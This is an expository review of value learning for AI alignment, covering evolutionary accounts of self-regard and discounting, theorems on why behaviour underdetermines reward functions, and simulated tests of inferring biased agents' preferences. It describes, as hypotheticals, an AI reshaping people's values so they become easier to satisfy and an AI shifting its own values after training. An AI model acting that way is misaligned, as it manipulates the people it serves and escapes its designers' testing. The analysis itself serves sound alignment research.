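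*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* also gives an account of when people err. Human preferences evolved among hunter-gatherers and can go wrong in conditions they never met, which biologists call mismatch. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. Identifying a mismatch doesn't determine whether an AI should stop someone eating cake, so the proposal falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One commenter said that this made it a continuation of Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), and the author accepted that the subtitle, "an Alternative Proposal to CEV", was an oversimplification.

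A deeper problem with using mismatch as a theory of error is that it identifies preferences that reduce reproduction in present conditions, and people may not regard those preferences as mistakes. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children leave fewer descendants than they could, but an assistant that tried to correct this would be badly misaligned. To distinguish the couple from the cake-eater, the assistant has to know what each would endorse on reflection.

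Another commenter argued that human values conflict, that some, such as ambition and the desire to dominate, would be dangerous in an AI, and that evolved morality favours one's own tribe. The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, and that an AI aligned with human values would care about people's survival without wanting to preserve itself. The author also argued that people should now treat the whole species as one tribe, because some alliances have nuclear weapons and extinction is permanent. This argument is sensible, but it relies on reasoning about modern conditions, which suggests that the commenter was right to doubt that inherited preferences alone lead to concern for everyone.

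The post also admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and that an AI would have to nearly complete the field before it could fully learn human values. For now, the definition gives researchers something to study but offers little for an algorithm to start from. Self-regard and discounting offer more than most values do, because biologists have mathematical theories of both.

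### Self-regard and kin selection

Relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carrier help them. In 1964, William Hamilton expressed this as a rule. Selection favours helping when r × B is greater than C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is how many more offspring the recipient can expect, and C is how many fewer the helper can expect. Suppose a woman who helps her full sibling can expect one fewer child, and the sibling three more. For full siblings r is 1/2, so r × B is 1.5 and selection favours helping. If the recipient were a first cousin, r would be 1/8 and r × B only 0.375, so selection wouldn't favour helping.

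Relatedness therefore acts like w, the weight on another person's gain in the simple formula for self-regard. The rule predicts a weight of 1/2 for a sibling, 1/8 for a cousin and about zero for a stranger. These weights explain why people favour themselves and their families, but not why most dictators gave something to a stranger. Biologists usually attribute this generosity to returned favours and reputation, while *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* attributes it to the compromises that hold groups together.

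A designer couldn't set w equal to relatedness. Hamilton's rule is about numbers of offspring, not how people weigh money or comfort. People also become attached to those they live with, whether or not they are related. An algorithm that gave an adopted child a weight of zero would have to explain everything the parents gave up for the child by some private benefit to themselves. Kin selection supports a general tendency toward self-regard, and perhaps a rough ordering of relatives, but it doesn't provide a weight for any particular pair of people.

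### Discounting and the risk of loss

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive discounting from the risks and costs of waiting. Their rule is to wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to take it when the two rates are equal. Suppose a store of food grows by the same amount every day. It grows by about 10% on day 10 and about 5% on day 20, so an animal with a discount rate of 5% a day should eat it on day 20.

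In evolutionary theory, the discount rate is the risk of death plus the growth rate of the population. The risk of death counts because an animal that dies while waiting gets nothing, and population growth counts because a child born later is a smaller share of the population. In one human-like example, Tannira and Bettencourt find population growth of about 1.8% a year, and their formula for mortality gives a risk of death of about 0.5% a year at age 25. That makes the discount rate at 25 about 2.3%, far below the roughly 18% of someone who values $100 today and $120 in a year equally.

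Mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than researchers observe in people and animals. Tannira and Bettencourt reply that death is only one of the reasons not to wait. Food can spoil, something can interrupt the wait, and an animal that is waiting may miss other opportunities. These effects add up, and over short periods they can be much larger than the risk of death. This explanation is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the gap each effect would close. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend experiments that separately vary the growth of a reward and the risk of losing it.

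Risk can also explain the hyperbolic shape of discounting. A known, constant risk of losing a reward leads to exponential discounting. If the risk is unknown, the agent has to average the discount factor over the possible risks, and for one spread of risks the average is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is the average risk. Suppose a payer offers someone $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The payer may be reliable, with a 1% chance of defaulting each day, or unreliable, with a 50% chance. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she expects tomorrow's payment to arrive with probability 0.745. The $110 is worth about $82 to her, so she takes the $100. If the payments are due in 30 and 31 days, she expects about $37 from the first and $40 from the second, so she prefers to wait for the $110. An unreliable payer would almost certainly have defaulted by then, so the extra day adds little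 risk.

Her two answers look like those of the hyperbolic discounter who planned to wait for $110 and then took the $100. But if the payer hasn't defaulted by day 30, she can be almost certain that the payer is reliable, so she waits one more day as planned. Uncertainty about risk can therefore produce a hyperbolic curve without broken plans, at least in someone who learns from experience. Tannira and Bettencourt say they did not derive the kind of present bias that Imai and colleagues measured.

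In this example, her impatience comes from a belief about the payer, which belongs in the behavioural model but isn't an error. An assistant that knew the payment was safe should wait for the $110, and one that shared her doubts should take the $100. Whether her impatience is a bias or a value becomes a question only if she would still take the $100 knowing that the $110 was safe. To answer it, an algorithm would need information about her beliefs about the risks and about how her rewards change over time, because a reward that grows slowly leads to the same choices as a high discount rate. Similarly, Tannira and Bettencourt show that someone who can barely afford to live may look extremely impatient because she has almost nothing to spare for the future.

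### Whether evolutionary origins discredit a value

An evolutionary explanation of a value can also be a reason to doubt that value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to such an argument, people aren't justified in holding a particular value because natural selection shaped it, and natural selection doesn't track which values are correct. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use this kind of argument against egoism, but not against impartial benevolence.

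Kin selection poses a problem for basing an AI's objective on self-regard. The better it explains why people favour themselves, the stronger the case that they would do so even if it were unjustified. This objection applies less to discounting future rewards, because impatience can be a response to a real risk of losing the reward. Any impatience that remained when a reward was known to be safe would be as open to doubt as self-regard.

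Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". Some philosophers reject them because the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. Others hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, so an evolutionary origin is no evidence of error. Dale and Saad answer that some debunking arguments would survive even then, since people might abandon a value on reflection once they learned where it came from. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* avoids the argument by describing what people value without claiming that they are right to value it. But then evolution can't be the reason for an AI to pursue those values, and the designer has to supply another one. (Whether an AI ought to share people's evolved partiality is a separate moral question.)

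These arguments could matter even if they are wrong, because an AI might find them convincing. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that first encounters them after training could change its values in ways that its designers never tested. They doubt that designers could prevent this by keeping the premises out of its training data. Excluding them would be impossible for an AI that learned human values through evolutionary psychology, because the first thing it would be taught is that evolution shaped those values.

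### Values that an AI can change

Human genes change very little in a lifetime, but values also depend on upbringing and culture. All healthy people get hungry, for example, yet French and American attitudes to food differ. This creates a problem for an AI that learns what people want and acts on it, because its actions will affect what they want next. If its objective is to satisfy whatever values people have, it can do well by making them want things that are easy to provide.

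A designer could tell the AI to use only values that the AI had not influenced, but it's hard to say what those would be. Hunter-gatherer life is closest to the conditions in which human preferences evolved, but people living that way would have no views about most of what a modern AI has to decide. Values recorded just before advanced AI arrived would be better informed, but they would become less useful as technology changed. Biology offers a partial answer, because inherited systems such as hunger and fear limit how far an AI could shift what people want. However, these limits still allow large shifts, and genetic engineering might change them.

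Sotala suggests a different safeguard, in which the AI judges its own influence by the person's current values. It could nudge her towards values that were easier to satisfy only if she already approved of such nudging. This would stop it from rewriting her brain to make her easy to please, if she objected to that. The safeguard would be weaker against gradual influence, because each small change she accepted would alter the values by which she judged the next.

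## Mathematical limits on inferring values from behaviour

Surveys and biology don't give a designer exact figures for any one person's patience or generosity. The designer could try to infer them by observing the person for a long time, but researchers have worked out what an algorithm couldn't learn about a person's wants even with unlimited data about her actions. These limits depend mostly on the algorithm's assumptions about how her wants lead to her actions.

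### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who moves through a set of situations and takes one action in each. The algorithm already has her whole policy, π, so observing her further would add no information. It searches for a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, their term for the behavioural model. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, that is, if the planner turns R into her policy.

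Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner p that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π whatever R is. This p is allowed because the definition doesn't require a planner to use the reward function it receives. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the result means that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. A father who reads to his daughter every night may love it, hate it or not care, and in each case there is a planner that would have him read to her.

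In 2016, Amin and Singh described two milder kinds of ambiguity. One, such as whether every reward is doubled, is harmless. An algorithm can resolve the other by watching an agent that always acts optimally in enough different environments. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because a planner that ignores the reward function can also return whatever the person does in each new environment.

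An AI might try to play safe by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. The measure of how badly this can go is regret, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Everitt and colleagues proved a limit in 2017, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem. For any policy π that the AI follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)).

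An AI's regret is how much less reward its policy is expected to earn than the best policy would. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have on any reward function. Suppose an AI has to press one of two buttons for someone. One button is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the AI doesn't know which is which. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the AI tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever button she prefers, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

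### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be:

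- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. On this account, the person wants nothing.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

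Each of these pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is at most K(π) + c, where c is a small constant. No fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every fitting pair. Together, the two inequalities show that each absurd pair is at most 2c more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

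The pair a sensible observer would choose is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each of the person's biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Observers also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about the observer's standards that is not in the policy.

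These arguments are plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann present their conclusion as a conjecture. If it is right, a preference for simplicity favours absurd explanations over sensible ones. The usual formalisation halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so a sensible pair that took 100 more bits than an absurd one would start out about 10^30 times less likely.

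Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible pair of planner and rewards from a pair in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the second program is longer by little more than two minus signs. An AI that adopted the reversed rewards would work against what the person wanted.

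These results depend partly on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for languages they call c-reasonable, in which building the absurd pairs or the mirror image from a fitting pair adds at most c to its length. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since this takes operations like flipping a sign or finding the largest number in a list, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Designing a special language would be of little use in practice, because the designer would already need to know the sensible pair to make the language favour it.

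Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If slow programs also count as complex, the indifferent planner with zero reward still rates as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. A designer could require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, which excludes all three absurd pairs. But someone could then combine those pairs, using one in half of all situations and another in the rest.

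The algorithm needs a normative assumption, a premise about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. One example is that people don't consistently choose what they like least, which would exclude the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. Some researchers try to learn the planner from data, but they also have to start from assumptions, such as that people are close to rational.

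Observing how a person reaches a decision might reduce the need for such assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. Sotala's proposal to study how the brain assigns value is appealing for the same reason. But a researcher would first have to establish which brain activity represents "chance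 of winning", and that also requires interpretation.

### Three explanations of a $3 gift

The difficulty that theorems establish for arbitrary planners also arises with ordinary explanations of a single gift. Suppose someone receives $10, keeps $7 and gives $3 to a stranger. Under the logarithmic formula from the dictator games, ln(own money) + w × ln(other person's money), w is the ratio of what she gives to what she keeps, or 3/7. This puts 30% of the total weight on the stranger and 70% on herself.

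One explanation is that these weights are her values and she made no error. An AI that divided another $10 on her behalf would then give the stranger $3. She may instead care equally about herself and the stranger (w = 1) but have a bias that shrinks the stranger's utility to 3/7 of its proper size when she decides. An AI that corrected the bias would give $5. Or she may not care about the stranger at all and give only because people are watching. If this pressure adds (3/7) × ln(gift) to what she maximises, she again gives $3, but an AI that excluded the pressure from her values would give nothing.

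These explanations all solve the same equation. Let w be her real concern for the stranger, b the factor by which a bias multiplies it, and a the pressure from an audience. She gives $3 whenever w × b + a = 3/7. Observing more gifts of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of this total but would not reveal the separate values of w, b and a.

Observing her in private could separate some of them. Suppose she gives only $1.50 when nobody is watching. The total is then 3/17, or about 0.18, compared with 0.43 in public. If the algorithm assumes that an audience has no effect when it is absent, it can conclude that a is about 0.25 and that most of her apparent concern was social pressure. But this conclusion depends on an assumption that may be false, since some people feel watched even when they are alone. The private gift also would not separate w from b if the bias affected all her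 decisions.

The reverse of her utility function also fits her behaviour. If the gift had to be between $1 and $9, an AI that had adopted this reversed function would give away $9, because the original function ranks that division last.

### Discounting can leave the best plan undetermined

Skalse and Abate prove that a person's behaviour could leave open what would be best for her, even if the designer knew the right behavioural model, including exactly how the person discounts the future and whether she foresees her own preference reversals.

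In Skalse and Abate's gym example, described earlier, the full plan of buying a membership and exercising is worth 1 at the start, exercising is worth −1 once the agent has paid, and going home is always worth 0. To allow for random error, Skalse and Abate define Boltzmann versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, which differ in how they calculate an action's value.

The naive agent assumes it will follow through on whatever plan looks best now, so it values buying at 1. If β is 1, it buys the membership 73% of the time and, once it has bought it, exercises 27% of the time. The sophisticated agent expects to go home after paying, so it values buying at −1 and buys only 27% of the time. The resolute agent keeps using its initial weights, which make exercising worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it usually buys the membership and usually exercises.

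An algorithm that confuses these agents will infer the wrong preferences. Suppose it models a naive person as sophisticated. She usually buys the membership and usually goes home, so the algorithm infers that she expected to go home when she bought it. If it assumes that going home is worth 0, it can explain her behaviour only by assigning the membership itself a value of 1, when its true value to her is −1.

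But even with the right model, behaviour doesn't determine a single reward function. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions produce the same naive behaviour exactly when Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the values that the naive agent gives to action a in situation s under each reward function. The amount Φ(s) can differ between situations but must be the same for every action within one. They call this naive potential shaping, and prove the corresponding result for sophisticated agents. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, so subtracting the same amount from all of them doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

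In the gym example, anyone who has exercised receives the benefits, so the last step involves no choice and Φ can take any value there. The original person can be compared with a second person, also naive, who likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | Original person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
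| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as she sees it at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as she sees it at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted value of buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted value of buying and going home | −1 | 1 |

Both people buy the membership 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time, so an algorithm could never tell them apart by watching them in this environment. But an assistant that treated discounting as a bias should get the original person to exercise and let the second one go home. The right help would still differ if the assistant kept the discount weights and held each person to the plan that was best at the start. By those weights, exercising is best for the original person, while buying the membership and going home is best for the second, with a value of 1 compared with 0.5.

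Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment they consider, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with a given γ. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 for the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t). Even then, the weights differ two steps away, where the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4, and this difference matters in some environments.

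If a person discounts exponentially with random error, and the AI plans in the same environment with the same discount factor γ, it doesn't matter that more than one reward function fits her behaviour, because they all rank all policies in the same order. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the AI's discounting differs from hers, as it always does when the designer treats her discounting as a bias. Treating discounting as a value may be wrong, but it requires less information from the data.

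The theorems cover only environments in which every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps, partly because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. Skalse and Abate haven't fully characterised the ambiguity for resolute agents, and they prove only that a misleading reward function exists. An algorithm with other evidence might reject that function. For example, if the original person also paid for a medical treatment with the same benefits as exercise, the algorithm would have reason to think she valued those benefits.

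### How wrong a behavioural model can be

In practice, every behavioural model is somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. If the designer only needs the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann-rational model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each situation most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the designer needs the ranking of all policies, the person has to be Boltzmann-rational, but the algorithm can be wrong about β by any amount.

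So the algorithm doesn't need an estimate of how much random error people make, but it is much more vulnerable to systematic error. The original gym-goer exercises only 27% of the time, although exercising is best for her if later rewards count in full. An algorithm that used the Boltzmann-rational model without discounting would infer that going home was better for her.

Skalse and Abate also found that the standard models don't tolerate a wrong discount parameter (γ), but their test counted any difference in the best policies as a failure. They expected a value close to the true γ to lead to similar policies. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is less reassuring. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in the opposite order).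 If γ is even slightly wrong, the algorithm can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the true one, and 0.5 is about the usual distance between two reward functions picked at random.

Such a tiny error can matter. Suppose someone gives next year a weight of 0.90 and accepts an offer that is worth 1 to her overall. An algorithm that assumes a weight of 0.92 could infer that the offer costs her 91 now and brings her 100 next year, because 0.92 × 100 − 91 = 1. An AI that combined this reward function with the correct weight would value the offer at 0.90 × 100 − 91 = −1 and refuse it, although she accepts it. If the algorithm assumed 0.901, the same could happen with an inferred cost of 1,801 and benefit of 2,000.

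This worst case requires large gains and losses that almost cancel out. If the designer knew that nothing in the offer was worth more than 100, an error of 0.001 in the weight could change its value by at most 0.1, too little to reverse the decision. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. However, a designer who fixed γ at a national average would be wrong by far more than 0.001 for most people, because patience varies so much within countries.

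There is also no guarantee if the algorithm is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, because they can produce a reward function with nearly the opposite ranking. With β at 1, someone who values A above B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with an equally slight preference for B chooses A 49.75% of the time. A difference of half a percentage point in the data therefore reverses the inferred preference. This mistake would do the person very little harm, because she hardly cares which she gets, but the distance measure ignores the strength of preferences. The result about γ is more worrying in practice. Its proof covers exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a slightly wrong hyperbolic curve would do as much damage.

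### Restrictions and richer data

Research since 2025 has made the missing assumptions more explicit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that in the standard case, where γ and the effects of every action are known, behaviour identifies the reward function only up to a potential, an amount that depends on the situation. Researchers have to add a restriction to obtain a single reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the reward of one reference action in every situation.

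Setting the value of going home to 0 in the gym example is a restriction of this kind. It leaves the benefits of exercise undetermined, because going home isn't an option at the last step, so the designer would have to fix their value as well. The assistant's decision depends on that value, so a restriction can make the answer unique without making it correct. The assistant would send both people to exercise if the value were fixed at 30, and both home if it were fixed at 0.

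Richer data are more promising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that what an algorithm learns from sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, even though the algorithm hasn't fully identified the reward function. Offering both gym-goers a treatment with the benefits of exercise would provide some of this variety and help distinguish them, since only the original person would be willing to pay much for it. The algorithm would still need a behavioural model to interpret the payment.

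A system that infers people's values from their behaviour would need to know what each person believed and which options they had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can mix people's beliefs and constraints with their preferences. A commuter who takes a slow bus because she hasn't heard of the new train would seem to put a low value on her time.

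Two papers drop the usual assumption that the person stays the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the reward function to change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. One of its remedies is to prefer explanations in which the reward function changes rarely. This is reasonable for most adults, but it would make someone whose wishes change often look steadier than she is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward function of an agent that is still learning, and notes that several earlier attempts to model human error assumed a fixed policy. An algorithm that assumes a beginner has finished learning could treat her repeated mistakes as preferences.

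### What a fixed regularity can and cannot supply

Fixing a regularity in advance can supply some of the missing assumptions. Suppose the designer requires the reward function to value the person's own money and to give the stranger's money a weight between 0 and 1. In the $10 example, this requirement excludes a reward of zero everywhere and the mirror image. It also keeps the AI's gift between $0 and $5, but leaves open whether the gift is $0, $3 or $5.

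A tighter constraint on w would help more. If w had to be between 0.3 and 0.5, the AI would give between $2.31 and $3.33. But experiments on giving can't justify that range, because they measure the total w × b + a rather than w itself. The average gift in dictator games corresponds to a total of about 0.4. People could give that amount because they care that much about strangers, because they care equally about everyone but are biased, or because they don't care about strangers but are under pressure to give. Even if everyone in the world kept $7 out of $10, that wouldn't determine w, because they might all share a bias.

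A fixed discount curve can explain why someone abandons a plan. An algorithm given the gym-goer's curve and the fact that she was naive wouldn't have to infer from her going home that she didn't care about fitness. To infer that she did care, it would need evidence of what she would give up for the benefits in some other situation. If the curve were wrong for her, the algorithm could no longer rely on it to explain why she went home.

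Neither regularity, in any version, determines whether it belongs in the behavioural model or the reward function. The designer could ask the person whether she regrets keeping the $7 or skipping the gym. Her answer would be useful, but it is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applies to it as much as to her purchases. To learn from her answer, the algorithm has to assume that what she says after reflection is closer to her values than what she did at the time.

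## Inference algorithms tested on biased decision-makers

Behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, so every inference algorithm has to assume something about how people err. A designer can specify a bias in advance, have the algorithm learn it from data, or treat all errors as random. To compare these options, researchers need decision-makers whose preferences they already know. Nobody knows a real person's reward function, so most early tests used simulated people.

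### Building temptation into the model

Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into an algorithm that watches an agent walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The agent takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU(s, a, d)), where α plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann-rational model and d is a delay. The expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

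where U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts it with a delay of d + 1, as if it would still be looking at the future from today's distance. The sophisticated agent predicts it with a delay of 0, which is the delay that both kinds of agent use when they actually act.

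Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 20. The short route passes the doughnut shop after 6 steps and reaches the café after 8. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/7, about 1.4, and the café 20/9, about 2.2, so the naive agent sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 20/3, about 6.7, so it stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop at the shop too. If a longer route reaches the café in 10 steps without passing the shop, the agent takes it, because at the start that route is worth 20/11, about 1.8, which is more than the doughnut's 1.4.

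An algorithm can infer an agent's utilities from its route. If an agent known to be naive, with a discount parameter k of 1, sets off for the café and then stops for a doughnut, the café's utility must be between 12.9 and 30. Below 12.9 the agent would not have set off for the café, and above 30 it would not have stopped for the doughnut. If k is 2, the upper limit rises to 50. The algorithm therefore has to estimate k and the utilities together.

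Evans and colleagues had their algorithm estimate the agent's utilities, k, α, its beliefs about which restaurants were open, and its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). The algorithm started with equal probabilities over a range of values for each and raised the probability of the combinations that best explained the route. It explained the naive agent's route either by naivety or by a very high level of random error. When a noodle shop on the detour was closed, another possible explanation was that the agent wanted noodles and did not know about the closure.

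In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop in two of three episodes and took the detour to the café in the third. The algorithm estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. The detour is hard to explain unless the agent wanted to reach the café, while a hungry agent might stop for doughnuts even if it liked the café more. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as random error. The 0.59 estimate is only slightly above even, and it rose when the researchers changed the starting assumptions to make high levels of random error less likely.

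Because the agent was fictional, Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then rated four explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. In the second, 31 people explained the naive route and 40 explained the detour in their own words, without seeing any earlier trips. The judges and the algorithm agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

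In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same three episodes as the algorithm, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The experiments show that the algorithm explains behaviour much as people do, but people and the algorithm could make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

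### Learning the bias from data

A designer who builds a bias into an inference algorithm has to pick the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An algorithm that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, when he had only underestimated how long the paper would take.

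Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such mistakes by learning the behavioural model. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies matched the observed ones, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Since any reward function fits any behaviour under some behavioural model, they also needed assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two alternatives. In one, they gave the algorithm the person's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it learned how she planned from those and inferred her rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it none of the rewards but assumed that she was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards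 together to fit her behaviour.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some people planned optimally, and some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Others were myopic, planning only a few steps ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six types was simulated with and without random error. The score is the reward an optimal planner would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published scores over the six types.

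| Method | Without random error | With random error | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learning the bias with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learning the bias and assuming near-optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planning, assuming optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

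On average across all twelve kinds of person, learning the bias worked better than assuming a fixed one. The gain was largest for hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For them, the algorithm that was given some rewards scored about 99, while the same network scored about 76 when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Without random error, however, the network gained nothing on average from learning the bias, and it lost about 9 points because it could only approximate the planning calculation. An exact calculation that treated everyone as optimal scored 96, even though five of the six types were not. Shah and colleagues suggest that this false assumption did so little harm because, as long as a biased person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who takes her to be optimal can still work out which square that is.

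They concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. For the optimal person, exact planning scored 98, and learning the bias scored between 87 and 89. But the conclusion doesn't extend to people who make random errors. For them, exact planning scored only 48, because assuming perfect behaviour lowered the score more than the network's approximations did.

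The same experiments show that a model can predict behaviour well but infer rewards poorly. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the network predicted an optimal person's moves on new maps 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that had this training. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but planning with its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum.

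### When a bias reveals more about preferences

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. In the doughnut example, someone who doesn't discount will walk past the shop whenever the café is worth more than 10. If someone with a k of 1 walks past it, the café must be worth more than 30 to her. Because an observer knows about her weakness for immediate rewards, her resistance is better evidence of how much she wants the café. But if she gives in, the observer learns less about her than they would about someone who doesn't discount.

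Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a general argument that an observer can learn more about preferences from an irrational person's choices than from a rational person's. Suppose one option is worth θ more than another, with θ positive. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better option, so her choices reveal nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2, so an observer who sees enough choices can estimate θ.

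Chan and colleagues then simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 random environments. The person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the observer knew her bias exactly. For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength at which the observer learned more after 30 steps than it did from a rational person. The exception was a bias that distorted the size of gains and losses. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made inference harder.

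The same effect appeared in a simulation of a driver changing lanes, where the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer did no better than guessing and gave the true weight a probability of about 25%. That probability rose to about 50% when the driver planned only three steps ahead, because such a driver would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough.

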